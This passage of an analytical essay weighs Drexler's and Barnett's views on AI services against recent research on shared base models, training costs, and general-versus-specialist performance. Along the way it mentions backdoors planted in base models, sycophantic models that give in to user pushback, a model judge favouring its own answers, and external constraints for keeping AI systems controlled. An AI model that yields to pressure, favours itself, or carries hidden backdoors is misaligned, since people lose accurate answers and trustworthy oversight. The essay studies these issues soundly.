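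Barnett was largely right that AI services would share base models, at least for AI agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that almost all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A price rise, an outage or a drop in safety at one of these suppliers could therefore affect many products at once. They also see an advantage similar to the one Barnett described, since evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. The index left out agents that work in a single field, such as legal analysis, so its figures may not hold for specialized products.

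Models that anyone can download also have family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One IBM model there has 146 descendants. Of the 18 derived directly from it, only five are fine-tuned versions. The rest are quantized, or compressed by storing the weights less precisely. A compressed copy is hardly a new specialist, so counting descendants can overstate a family's variety.

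A shared base model matters only if the models built from it inherit something important. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists five things they inherit: pretraining knowledge, the way the model splits text into tokens, its associations and cultural defaults, hidden contents such as memorized text or planted backdoors, and the licence terms. Most of the experiments below concern the associations.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models on each of two datasets, repeating each combination three times. They measured 32 biases familiar from human psychology, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

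*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in reward models, which score another model's possible answers during its training. One developer had trained two reward models on the same human preferences, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues traced this kind of difference to the pretrained models. A company that chooses a base model therefore also chooses some values, probably without knowing it.

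The company can try to train or prompt such tendencies away, but those that persist often come from pretraining. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They then posed the same choices in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. One model answered "Monarch" every time they asked directly and in 93% of the everyday settings. Biases that persisted across settings were more likely to match the pretrained model's favourite answer. Further fine-tuning for variety reduced them by only 4.5 percentage points, and better prompts by 1.6. Because these choices are harmless, the experiment is better evidence of where habits come from than of how dangerous they are.

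Later training shapes other flaws. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied how readily models give in to a user who pushes back without new evidence. They showed each model a short moral account, such as one in which the narrator swaps peanuts for the chocolate chips in cookies for an allergic friend. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then had the user disagree. Most of the 30 model lines already gave in before the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. But which questions a model gave in on depended mainly on that fine-tuning. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for Tülu 3 8B, starting from its answers without pressure. Adding results from a late checkpoint of its own training removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding results from another model built from the same base removed only 19%.

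So descendants inherit some tendencies, but not a fixed list of failures, which makes Barnett's point about control less reassuring. An inspector who tested only a base model might learn that its descendants will tend to give in to users, but would learn little about where they will do so. Overseeing a few developers is still easier than overseeing thousands of companies, but the inspector would have to test each adapted model as well.

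### Who can still apply Drexler's constraints

In his 2019 report, Drexler listed six ways to constrain an AI system from outside. They were attractive because they could work even if nobody understood the system's internal representations. He did not claim that any one of them was necessary or sufficient.

The list of constraints makes most sense if whoever builds a service also controls its training. Now one company often trains the model and another builds the service, either by renting access to the model over the internet or by downloading the weights if the developer has released them. This changes who can apply each constraint.

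| Drexler's constraint | Company building on someone else's model | Developer of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the information a system receives | Partly: it can restrict documents and searches, but cannot withhold what the model learned in pretraining | Yes, by choosing the training data |
| Limit how much a model can hold, through distillation | Yes, if the licence and its budget allow | Yes |
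| Limit memory by restarting from a saved state | Mostly: it can begin each task afresh, but pretraining remains | Yes |
| Train on a focused curriculum | Only as a final step after broad pretraining | Yes, but the model would lose the breadth that customers pay for |
| Combine specialists for complex tasks | Yes, though they may all share one base model | Yes |
| Optimize hard for one task, so that spare abilities disappear | Not with rented access; with downloaded weights, by further training or distillation | Yes, but developers normally optimize for breadth |

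Limiting a system's information has weakened most as a safeguard for companies that build services on a shared base model. Drexler reasoned that information absent from a system's inputs, "in both training and use", will be absent from its outputs, and that a component cannot pass on information it does not have. But a bank that builds a customer assistant this way controls only the information supplied in use. Even if the bank gives it no chemistry documents, the assistant may still be able to discuss chemistry from what the base model learned in training.

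The limit on memory has survived much better. Drexler wanted to separate performing tasks from learning, and a model with fixed weights does this by default. The railway company can start a new session for every complaint, so nothing carries over from one passenger to the next. The company loses this protection only if it adds memory to the product.

A company can still combine specialists, but if it wants real variety, it has to use specialists built on different base models. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents they studied let customers choose among model providers.

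Drexler counted on optimization to remove abilities that a system didn't need for its task. He suggested that developers could increase this pressure by penalizing computation more heavily than its real price. Developers of general models optimize at least as hard as he imagined, but they train models to predict all kinds of text, which rewards broad abilities instead of removing them.

The company that runs a service generally still controls the constraints applied while it is running, but the base model's developer now largely controls those applied during training. The developer has a commercial reason not to use them, because a model that could only sort complaints would have few buyers.

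### Access, tools and permissions

Even so, the risk may depend more on deployment than on the base model. A model does nothing until somebody runs it, and whoever deploys it decides who has access, which tools it can call and what it may do without approval.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use phishing emails to make this case. A typical one mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a link. The email is ordinary, and the harm is in the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses. They compare trying to make a model that can't be misused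 to trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things.

The comparison to a computer is fair for a general model, but not for the specialized systems Drexler imagined, because a narrow tool such as a pocket calculator is hard to use for fraud. So the argument supports part of the third reading: developers cannot easily make the base model safe against misuse because it is as general as a computer.

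Narayanan and Kapoor mostly confine their claim to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce them. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. That seems right, but it leaves open which measures belong in the model and which outside it.

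The case for looking at the product is especially strong for agents. Staufer and colleagues describe two that both use OpenAI models. ChatGPT Agent can act on websites, but it works inside a hosted virtual computer and asks the user for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to automate office work, acts mainly on a company's own databases and tools, and users can set it to run without approval whenever a record changes. Tests of the underlying models would not reveal these differences. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators who read only a model's documentation may be falsely reassured. They found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents they studied.

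Permissions apply to a product, not to the model weights it runs on. If Drexler's translation system had really been unable to do anything but translate, it would have kept that limit no matter who ran it. A translation app that runs on a general model is limited only by the software around it, so another company with access to the same model can build a product without those limits.

Setting sensible permissions also requires knowing what the model might do. Staufer and colleagues point out that a company deploying an agent cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour, while the agent's platform cannot anticipate every use. If someone found a backdoor in a popular base model, thousands of companies would have to reconsider permissions that had looked reasonable. The railway company might have to change little, since its sorter can only return three labels and so cannot do much harm even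 if the model is badly flawed. It would have more reason to worry if it had since let the same model pay refunds.

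## Training costs and the economics of a few general models

Developers build broad abilities into a model because they can sell them many times over. Drexler expected cost to favor narrower systems, since a developer with one task in mind has no reason to pay for abilities the task doesn't use. Both arguments are sound for the developers they describe, and which one fits the industry depends on how much it costs to train a system and how much of that money also pays for abilities that other tasks use.

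### When a shared model is cheaper

Suppose there are *N* tasks to automate. Training a separate system for each costs *c* per task, or *Nc* in total. The alternative is to train one general model at a fixed cost *F* and adapt it to each task at a cost *a*, for a total of *F* + *Na*. The general model is cheaper when

$$F + Na < Nc, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad N > \frac{F}{c-a}.$$

Sharing saves *c* − *a* on each task, and the formula gives the number of tasks needed to recover the fixed cost *F*. If adapting the general model costs at least as much as starting afresh (*a* ≥ *c*), no number of tasks will recover it.

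In his 2023 reassessment of Drexler, Barnett used invented figures to compare the cost of automating tasks separately with the cost of using a general model. In his example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The two approaches therefore break even at one task, and the general model is cheaper for two or more.

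| Tasks | Separate systems | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

These figures overstate the savings from sharing a general model, because they make it slightly cheaper than a system that does one task. Real general models cost far more than most of the specialized systems they replace. If a general model cost $10 billion, a typical specialized system $10 million and each adaptation $1 million, sharing would save money only after about 1,100 tasks, which is still a modest number for a technology with thousands of uses.

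The most important assumption is that *a* is small. If each adaptation in Barnett's example cost $900 billion, sharing would break even at ten tasks, and at $990 billion it would take a hundred. Adaptation also limits the savings however many tasks there are, because the average cost per task is *F*/*N* + *a*, which approaches *a* as *N* grows. In Barnett's example, adaptation makes up more than half the total cost after the thousandth task.

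The formula leaves out quality, timing and running costs. An adapted model has to do each job about as well as a specialist would, and somebody has to finance *F* before most of the tasks have brought in any revenue. Running costs can make a smaller model the better choice for a task that is run often.

Once a developer has paid for a general model, its customers don't have to weigh *F* directly. The railway company that wants to sort complaints compares the price of adapting the model, including the developer's margin, with the price of building its own sorter. If adapting is cheaper, it uses the general model, even if no other company wants the same thing. A general model is therefore used for many small tasks, none of which would have justified training it alone.

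### Shared costs in the 2019 report

Drexler's fleet of self-driving cars already depended on sharing the cost of training. With *N* cars, each accounts for only 1/*N* of the computation, and the fleet gathers a given amount of experience *N* times faster than a single car would. Each car also needs less human supervision. If people have to give advice only the first time any car meets a new situation, each car in a large fleet will rarely need it.

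But the cars are copies doing much the same job. Drexler recommended central training for "deployments of agents that share similar tasks". The average cost for copies is just *F*/*N*, with no *a*, because a new car needs only a download. Extending the saving to unrelated tasks adds *a* back, and in 2019 it was far from obvious that *a* would be small, because skills were transferring badly even between video games.

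Later in the report, he says more loosely that developers can spread training costs over "an indefinitely large number of task-performing systems", which could include systems with different tasks. But in the same passage he suggests that broad abilities will often come from coordinating narrower ones, with separate training processes running in parallel. So he understood that many systems can share a fixed training cost, but he didn't apply this idea to a single model that serves everyone.

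His estimates of training costs explain much of this. He estimated that training an image or speech recognition system took about 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations and training a translation system about 10<sup>21</sup>. A machine that cost $150,000 in 2017, running at full speed, could train the recognition system in about three hours and the translation system in under two weeks. At those prices, *c* was so low that sharing could save almost nothing. The 10<sup>25</sup> operations that Barnett had in mind would take the same machine more than 300 years.

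### What frontier models cost now

Companies rarely publish the cost of training a single model, so the best current figures are company-wide totals. Anthropic's are unusually detailed because it filed to go public in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of the year, so computing and infrastructure took more than half its revenue. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the computing bill went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Computing for customers therefore cost less than $3 billion, or under a fifth of revenue.

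One would expect this pattern from a business built on a shared model, which has a large cost before anyone uses the model and a much smaller cost for each use. Research and development includes experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run. A developer can't get a competitive model without those experiments and failures, so their costs belong in the fixed cost *F*.

Unlike the *F* in the formula, the real *F* is a cost that developers have to keep paying. *The finances of AI*, by the industry research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. In all of 2023 it had spent $433 million. Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's commitments for 2026 come to about $50 billion,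 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

As Anthropic's sales grew, the share of its model costs that went to running models rather than training them seems to have fallen. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running its models in 2025, so running them took about 40% of the total. In the first half of 2026 the share was below a third, even though revenue in those six months was more than three times that of all of 2025. The two figures come from different sources, which may separate training from running costs differently, but there is no sign in them that sales are outgrowing the fixed cost of training.

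Developers keep paying because a finished model loses value quickly. The price of a given level of performance falls steeply every year, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly price falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 25-fold on another, and 10-fold to 1,000-fold for language models more generally, depending on the level of performance.

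Falling prices help the railway company but hurt the developer, which has only a short time to recover the cost of each model. Epoch AI reports in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less. It concludes that a company could hardly keep its market without improving its models or offering something else, such as better integration with other software. *F* is therefore a recurring cost rather than a one-time one. Committing to it is also risky, because Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

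### A few firms and their followers

Barnett expected only a few firms to supply foundation models, because the fixed cost is so high. He thought that a firm even a factor of 100 behind the leader would have practically no market share. Anthropic's spending in 2023 was about one ninetieth of its current annual rate, so a company that now spent what Anthropic spent then would be about that far behind Anthropic (taking money as a rough stand-in for computation).

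His prediction of a few firms has held up well. Epoch AI counts five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Revenue is even more concentrated. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two companies do.

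The Chinese firms are also the best available test of what happens to companies that fall behind, though their models' capabilities are nowhere near 100-fold behind. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. If a lag of months goes with a tenth of the revenue, falling behind may hurt a company well before the point Barnett named. But nationality and pricing surely account for some of the difference in revenue.

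Revenue is also a poor measure of how much people use an open-weight model, because a company that downloads one and runs it on its own machines may pay the developer nothing. Companies have a practical reason to do this, since frontier models are expensive to run. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they all ran on frontier models, but billions if they ran on efficient open ones. A developer behind the frontier can therefore have almost no share of the revenue and a sizeable share of the work, so Barnett's forecast is much more likely to hold for revenue than for use.

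A leading developer that falls slightly behind its rivals seems to grow more slowly but suffer little other harm. Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for a period in 2026, and Mowshowitz connects this with the company's weaker third quarter. Its revenue still grew by 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion.

This concentration doesn't require the same few companies to own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together had only about 20–30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest could support many specialist systems, although nobody knows how much of it they use. Specialist systems do survive in some fields. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledged specialized AI tools such as AlphaFold,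 which predicts the shapes of proteins. The acknowledgements don't show whether researchers used the language model for the biology or only to edit their English.

### One jump or many steps

In Barnett's example, almost nothing is automated until someone has spent $999 billion, after which almost everything can be. He contrasted this large lump with Robin Hanson's prediction.

*Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (Bergal, 2019) explains Hanson's term "lumpiness" as the extent to which AI advances through a few big improvements instead of a slow, steady trickle. Hanson expected the trickle, and thought human-level AI was at least a century away. His review of Drexler's report, *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), notes that Drexler makes a similar argument about a different question. Hanson was concerned with whether innovation could suddenly put one small group far ahead of everyone, while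 Drexler was concerned with how many tasks it makes sense to give to one system. Innovation can be gradual even when one system does many tasks, because a new version of a general model may be only slightly better than the last one at each of ten thousand tasks.

Hanson sided with Drexler on tasks. He compared the fear of one giant AI to the prediction by Marx and Engels that capitalism would end with a few enormous firms. Economists have studied why that didn't happen, often as a question of "make or buy". A firm tends to make something itself if it has to coordinate the work closely with its central decisions, or if a useful contract would be hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy, and this keeps firms from growing without limit. Hanson saw no reason to expect AI services to be different. He granted that machine-learning systems had less visible structure than the software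 they replaced, but expected much larger systems to need much more of it.

The make-or-buy test gives mixed results for foundation models. The railway company buys because three labels are easy to specify and check. The model's developer could not buy the ability to reply in French separately, because it depends on the same weights as understanding the complaint and knowing what a refund is. The test also does little to explain the effect of a fixed cost of tens of billions of dollars, which favours large firms however easy it is to write contracts. Hanson suggested that anyone worried about large AI firms should remove the policies that favour them, such as taxes on trade between firms but not within them. That may be good advice, but it would make little difference to a training bill of this size.

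Hanson's view of innovation has held up better, although his estimate of a century now looks far too long. Innovation can come in small steps and still be fast. Revenue and spending have risen and prices have fallen very steeply, but across many successive models. Barnett allowed for this, noting that GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2, and that the suddenness of the change was still open to debate. He guessed that training computation would have to grow by five to ten orders of magnitude to get from a model that can barely automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything. If spending grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, five orders of magnitude would take about eight years and ten would take nearly seventeen. Cheaper computation would shorten both times.

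Sharing a fixed cost doesn't by itself produce a jump in automation. Suppose the developer in Barnett's example spends the $999 billion in ten equal instalments, and each one yields a model good enough for another tenth of the tasks. All the tasks still share the cost, and the general model is still far cheaper than separate systems, but automation now arrives in ten steps. Barnett's single jump also requires the model to be nearly useless until it is nearly finished, whereas developers have been selling unfinished general intelligence for years.

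### Costs that come back with each task

Another reason to doubt the jump is that *a* may be growing. Developers now build practice environments to make a model good at a particular kind of work. For insurance claims, a developer might create a mock claims system, fill it with invented customers, pay experts to write several hundred cases, and program an automatic check for each result. The model attempts every case many times, and training makes it more likely to use the approaches that succeeded. Very little of the mock claims system would help teach a model chip design.

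If this is where the money goes, the cost of automation again rises with the number of tasks, much as it did in Barnett's reading of Drexler's report. Genewein and colleagues observe that later training has begun to match or exceed pretraining in computation. That is some evidence that the money goes there, but it isn't conclusive, since some of that later training improves reasoning in general. Company accounts don't settle the question either. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. A practice environment could fall under almost any of these categories, depending on who built it and how.

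The formula shows what such costs would and wouldn't change. Let *e* be the cost of the practice environment for one task. A specialist trained from scratch would need the practice as well, so *e* goes onto both sides:

$$\frac{F}{(c+e)-(a+e)} = \frac{F}{c-a}.$$

Expensive practice doesn't change the break-even point, so it is no argument for going back to separate systems, but it does shrink the advantage of sharing one model. If every task in Barnett's example also needed $500 billion of practice, automating a thousand tasks would cost about $502 trillion with a general model and $1,500 trillion with separate systems. The general model would be three times cheaper instead of five hundred times cheaper. Each further task would cost another $501 billion, so companies would start with the tasks that are most valuable for their cost and work through the rest slowly. This is close to the gradual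 automation that Barnett thought foundation models had made obsolete.

How far this holds depends on whether practice on one task transfers to others. If a model that has practised on insurance claims needs half as much practice for mortgage applications, then *e* falls as the list of tasks gets longer. It falls only for the general model, because a claims specialist never works on mortgages. If each new task needed little extra practice, most of Barnett's argument would hold again.

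What a customer pays for adaptation also depends on who builds the training environment. When the developer of a general model builds the environment, the skill goes into the shared weights and every customer gets it, so adaptation still looks cheap to them. But the developer will choose tasks with many buyers, so it will pay for practice in programming long before it pays for practice in diagnosing faults in old railway signals. A railway company that wants the latter will probably have to build the environment itself. Starting from a general model would still save it *c* − *a*, but most of its spending would go to the practice.

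## General and specialist models compared on the same work

Using one model for many tasks saves money only if the adapted model does each job about as well as a specialist model. Drexler doubted it could, because he expected generality to bring diminishing returns.

Drexler's claim is about the disadvantage of breadth when everything else is equal, so a fair test needs general and specialist models that are otherwise similar, including in size. A specialist can beat a general model of its own size and still lose to one a hundred times larger. Most published comparisons use the best systems available at the time, which helps buyers choose but doesn't test Drexler's claim directly.

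### Finance and medicine in 2023

*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a language model built by Bloomberg, the financial data company, with 50 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Bloomberg trained it on a mixture of financial documents and general text to test whether good financial data would improve results on financial tasks. The model did better on these tasks than the general models of the time. On FiQA, which tests whether a model can tell favourable news items and posts from unfavourable ones, BloombergGPT scored 75 out of 100. Three general models scored between 51 and 53, although one of them had 176 billion parameters.

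OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave it many of the same tests and compared it with small models, each trained for one task.

| Task (scores out of 100) | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of news and posts (FiQA) | 75 | 88 | 87 |
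| Classifying headlines about commodity prices | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identifying how two named things in a company filing are related | not tested | 47 | 56 |
| Answering a series of questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. One of the older general models matched BloombergGPT on that task, so BloombergGPT's financial training data may not have helped even there. GPT-4's biggest lead was in answering questions about company reports, a task that requires several steps of arithmetic. Human experts scored 89 on the same questions.

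The small models did much better than BloombergGPT. They tied with GPT-4 on tone and beat it on headlines, names and relations. They were about as narrow as Drexler expected specialists to be. The model that found names scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements, but only 17 after training on text from elsewhere. BloombergGPT's breadth made it expensive, and it was still worse at reasoning than the next general model.

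Training on financial data did bring a gain, as BloombergGPT had shown by easily beating a general model more than three times its size on FiQA. The next generation of general models brought a bigger gain, and Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models may have won because they were larger.

Something similar happened in medicine that year. Google had fine-tuned its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which led the standard medical tests. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to match it with GPT-4 using only prompts. For each exam question, their program added the most similar questions from the benchmark's training set to the prompt, along with explanations GPT-4 had written. It then asked the question several times, reordering the answer options each time, and took the most common answer.

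Nori and colleagues called this method Medprompt. With it, GPT-4 set a record on all nine datasets they tried. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model and passed 90% accuracy for the first time. It needed about a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2, which could use 44 for one question. To guard against tuning their prompts to the test, Nori and colleagues kept a fifth of each dataset hidden until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that part than on the rest.

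Med-PaLM 2 was an adapted general model, so the comparison was between two ways of adapting such a model. GPT-4 had no special training for the exam, but Medprompt gave it worked exam questions, which are much more help than an instruction alone.

An earlier generation of models is a better test of Drexler's claim. Researchers had pretrained small models such as PubMedBERT on medical text rather than general text, and Nori and colleagues write that these had an "unambiguous advantage" at the time. So breadth did reduce medical performance when models were small. A plausible explanation is that small networks, unlike large ones, couldn't store general knowledge without losing some medical knowledge.

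### The mathematics olympiad

Google DeepMind attempted the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with a specialized system in 2024 and a general model in 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes both attempts.

The 2024 entry combined two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, that worked in formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Experts first had to translate the problems into these languages. After two to three days of computation, the system solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. In 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's main general model, read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems within the contest's limit of four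 and a half hours and earned 35 points, a gold-medal score.

The two sets of problems were different, so the seven-point gain is only a rough measure of improvement. The savings in time and human translation are clearer evidence that DeepMind benefited from the switch. However, DeepMind had given this general model more specialist preparation than the public version of Gemini, including extra reinforcement learning on proofs and multi-step problems, access to a collection of good solutions, and tips on approaching olympiad questions.

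DeepMind also kept working on AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry. A small program can confirm that a proof in Lean is correct, while the 2025 proofs needed human graders. Lean proofs keep this advantage even if a general model scores higher. Luong and Lockhart expect the most useful tools to combine fluent language with formal checking, so the narrow part would remain as a tool for the general one.

### Two studies of one clinical tool

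By 2026 general and specialist products were competing for the same customers in medicine. OpenEvidence is a language model trained on medical literature that answers doctors' questions with references. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and a similar tool from UpToDate with leading general models, and the general models performed better. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026.

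*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the argument that followed the original comparison, which took its questions from two public benchmarks and had a panel of three AI models grade the answers. General models may have seen those benchmarks' answers in training. One reviewer of the first version, in the journal's *Peer Review File*, accepted that the scores might be "directionally correct" but thought the study's flaws undermined its conclusions. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, had physicians rank the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and found the general models ahead again.

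OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It objected to the benchmarks and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system for their own medical AI and been refused. The researchers stood by their results and said they had made the required disclosures.

A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system wrote them. The general models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored plus 25 percentage points, Claude and Gemini about minus 2 each, and GPT-5.5 minus 21. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness,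 completeness, ease of checking and, by the widest margin, the quality of its sources.

GPT-5.5's poor result may be partly due to its short answers. Its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. But length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

A more serious problem is that the main set of 620 questions came from doctors' queries to OpenEvidence. One regular user, Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he uses it for simple lookups such as a drug dose and takes tricky cases to a general model. If other doctors do the same, a sample of OpenEvidence's queries will over-represent the work it does best. The study's figures fit this explanation, since OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 25 points to 14 when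 the questions came from HealthBench, one of the public benchmarks. OpenEvidence also ran the surveys and paid the physicians, though none of the researchers worked for the company.

Still, OpenEvidence won on HealthBench too, and among doctors who had no account with it. The first study, which used AI graders, had found the general models better on HealthBench. The use of AI graders may not explain the difference. When Feng and colleagues had AI models judge the same pairs as the physicians, the models also generally rated OpenEvidence best, though the study found that GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. The two studies also used different versions of GPT and Claude and different scoring methods, and nobody has separated these effects.

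Neither study isolates the effect of narrow training. OpenEvidence is a finished product, with its own sources and a style that suits doctors, and Feng and colleagues attribute its success to "targeted engineering and customization". They add that general models could serve similar purposes. If so, most of the specialist's advantage comes from work that someone could do on top of any good model, which is closer to Drexler's 2023 picture than to his 2019 one.

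### Medical training at equal size

A fairer test of specialization compares a medically trained model with its own base model. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. General models then close to the frontier, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored highest overall, but the medically trained models improved on their base models on nearly every measure.

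Baichuan M3, a medical model with 235 billion parameters, did about as well as a general Qwen model of the same size on questions with checkable answers, with a win rate of 0.598 to Qwen's 0.603. On open-ended questions, Baichuan M3 did better, with 0.568 to Qwen's 0.516. GPT-5.2 beat both models on both kinds of question. A smaller Baichuan model also did better than some much larger general models, so medical training can make up for a considerable difference in size.

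Studies of Google's MedGemma, a family of small medical models built from its general Gemma models, give a less consistent picture.

- In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was unusually good at naming specific disorders, but scored 82% on writing management plans, where the best general models scored 96%.
- In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), which used photographs of wounds that no model had seen, ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%. Neither version of MedGemma beat plain Gemma 3, so medical training brought no gain at all.
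- *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* often placed MedGemma second, while other medical models fell behind several general ones. It warns that the models differed in age and scale as well as in training, so the result doesn't show that medical training fails.

Specialist models can also lead in one branch of medicine and trail in another. *MEDSYN* (2026) tested models on complex cases that combine several kinds of evidence. Medical models diagnosed 64% of heart and lung cases correctly, compared with 60% for commercial general models and 46% for open general models about ten times the size of the medical ones. The paper suggests that these specialties depend on fixed links between the body and signals such as the shape of a heartbeat trace, and that focused training captures these links better than size does. However, the commercial models had the most even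 results across the eight specialties. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025), which compared models on medical images, also found that the specialists' advantages were inconsistent and that a little adaptation of the general models often changed which model did better.

Medical training usually helps a model of a given size, but moving to a newer and larger general model can often help more. Cost is the main reason for a developer like Google to keep a separate medical model. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the smallest MedGemma had one five-hundredth the compute cost of the most expensive model in its comparison, and that MedGemma beat much larger general models on some medical images. Google therefore prepares its main model for the hardest reasoning and maintains small medical models for people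 who can't afford to run the main one or want to adapt their own.

The same paper reports that MedGemma lost very little of Gemma's general ability. MedGemma is a specialist in that it is better at medicine, but it can still do much of what a general model does. Drexler expected optimization for one task to displace other abilities, but this kind of specialization hardly does.

*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a very small specialist model, with 0.1 billion parameters, that sorts patients' messages into a hospital's own categories. It beat both a general model with 7 billion parameters and a medical language model. The comparison is uneven, as the paper notes, because only the small model was trained on the hospital's data. Still, knowing how a drug works doesn't help much in deciding which desk handles a repeat prescription. Similarly, a few thousand of its own labelled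 complaints may help the railway company with its three piles of complaints more than a larger model would, although fine-tuning the larger model on those same complaints might work better still.

### Why breadth might cost something

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a mathematical argument that a single model must do worse than a set of specialists. Suppose that each task *k* has a best setting of the weights, θ<sub>k</sub>, and that these settings differ. A specialist can use its own. A general model has to use one setting θ for everything, and its average loss is roughly

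$$\sum_k \alpha_k L_k(\theta_k) \;+\; \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\lVert \theta-\theta_k\rVert^2_{H_k}.$$

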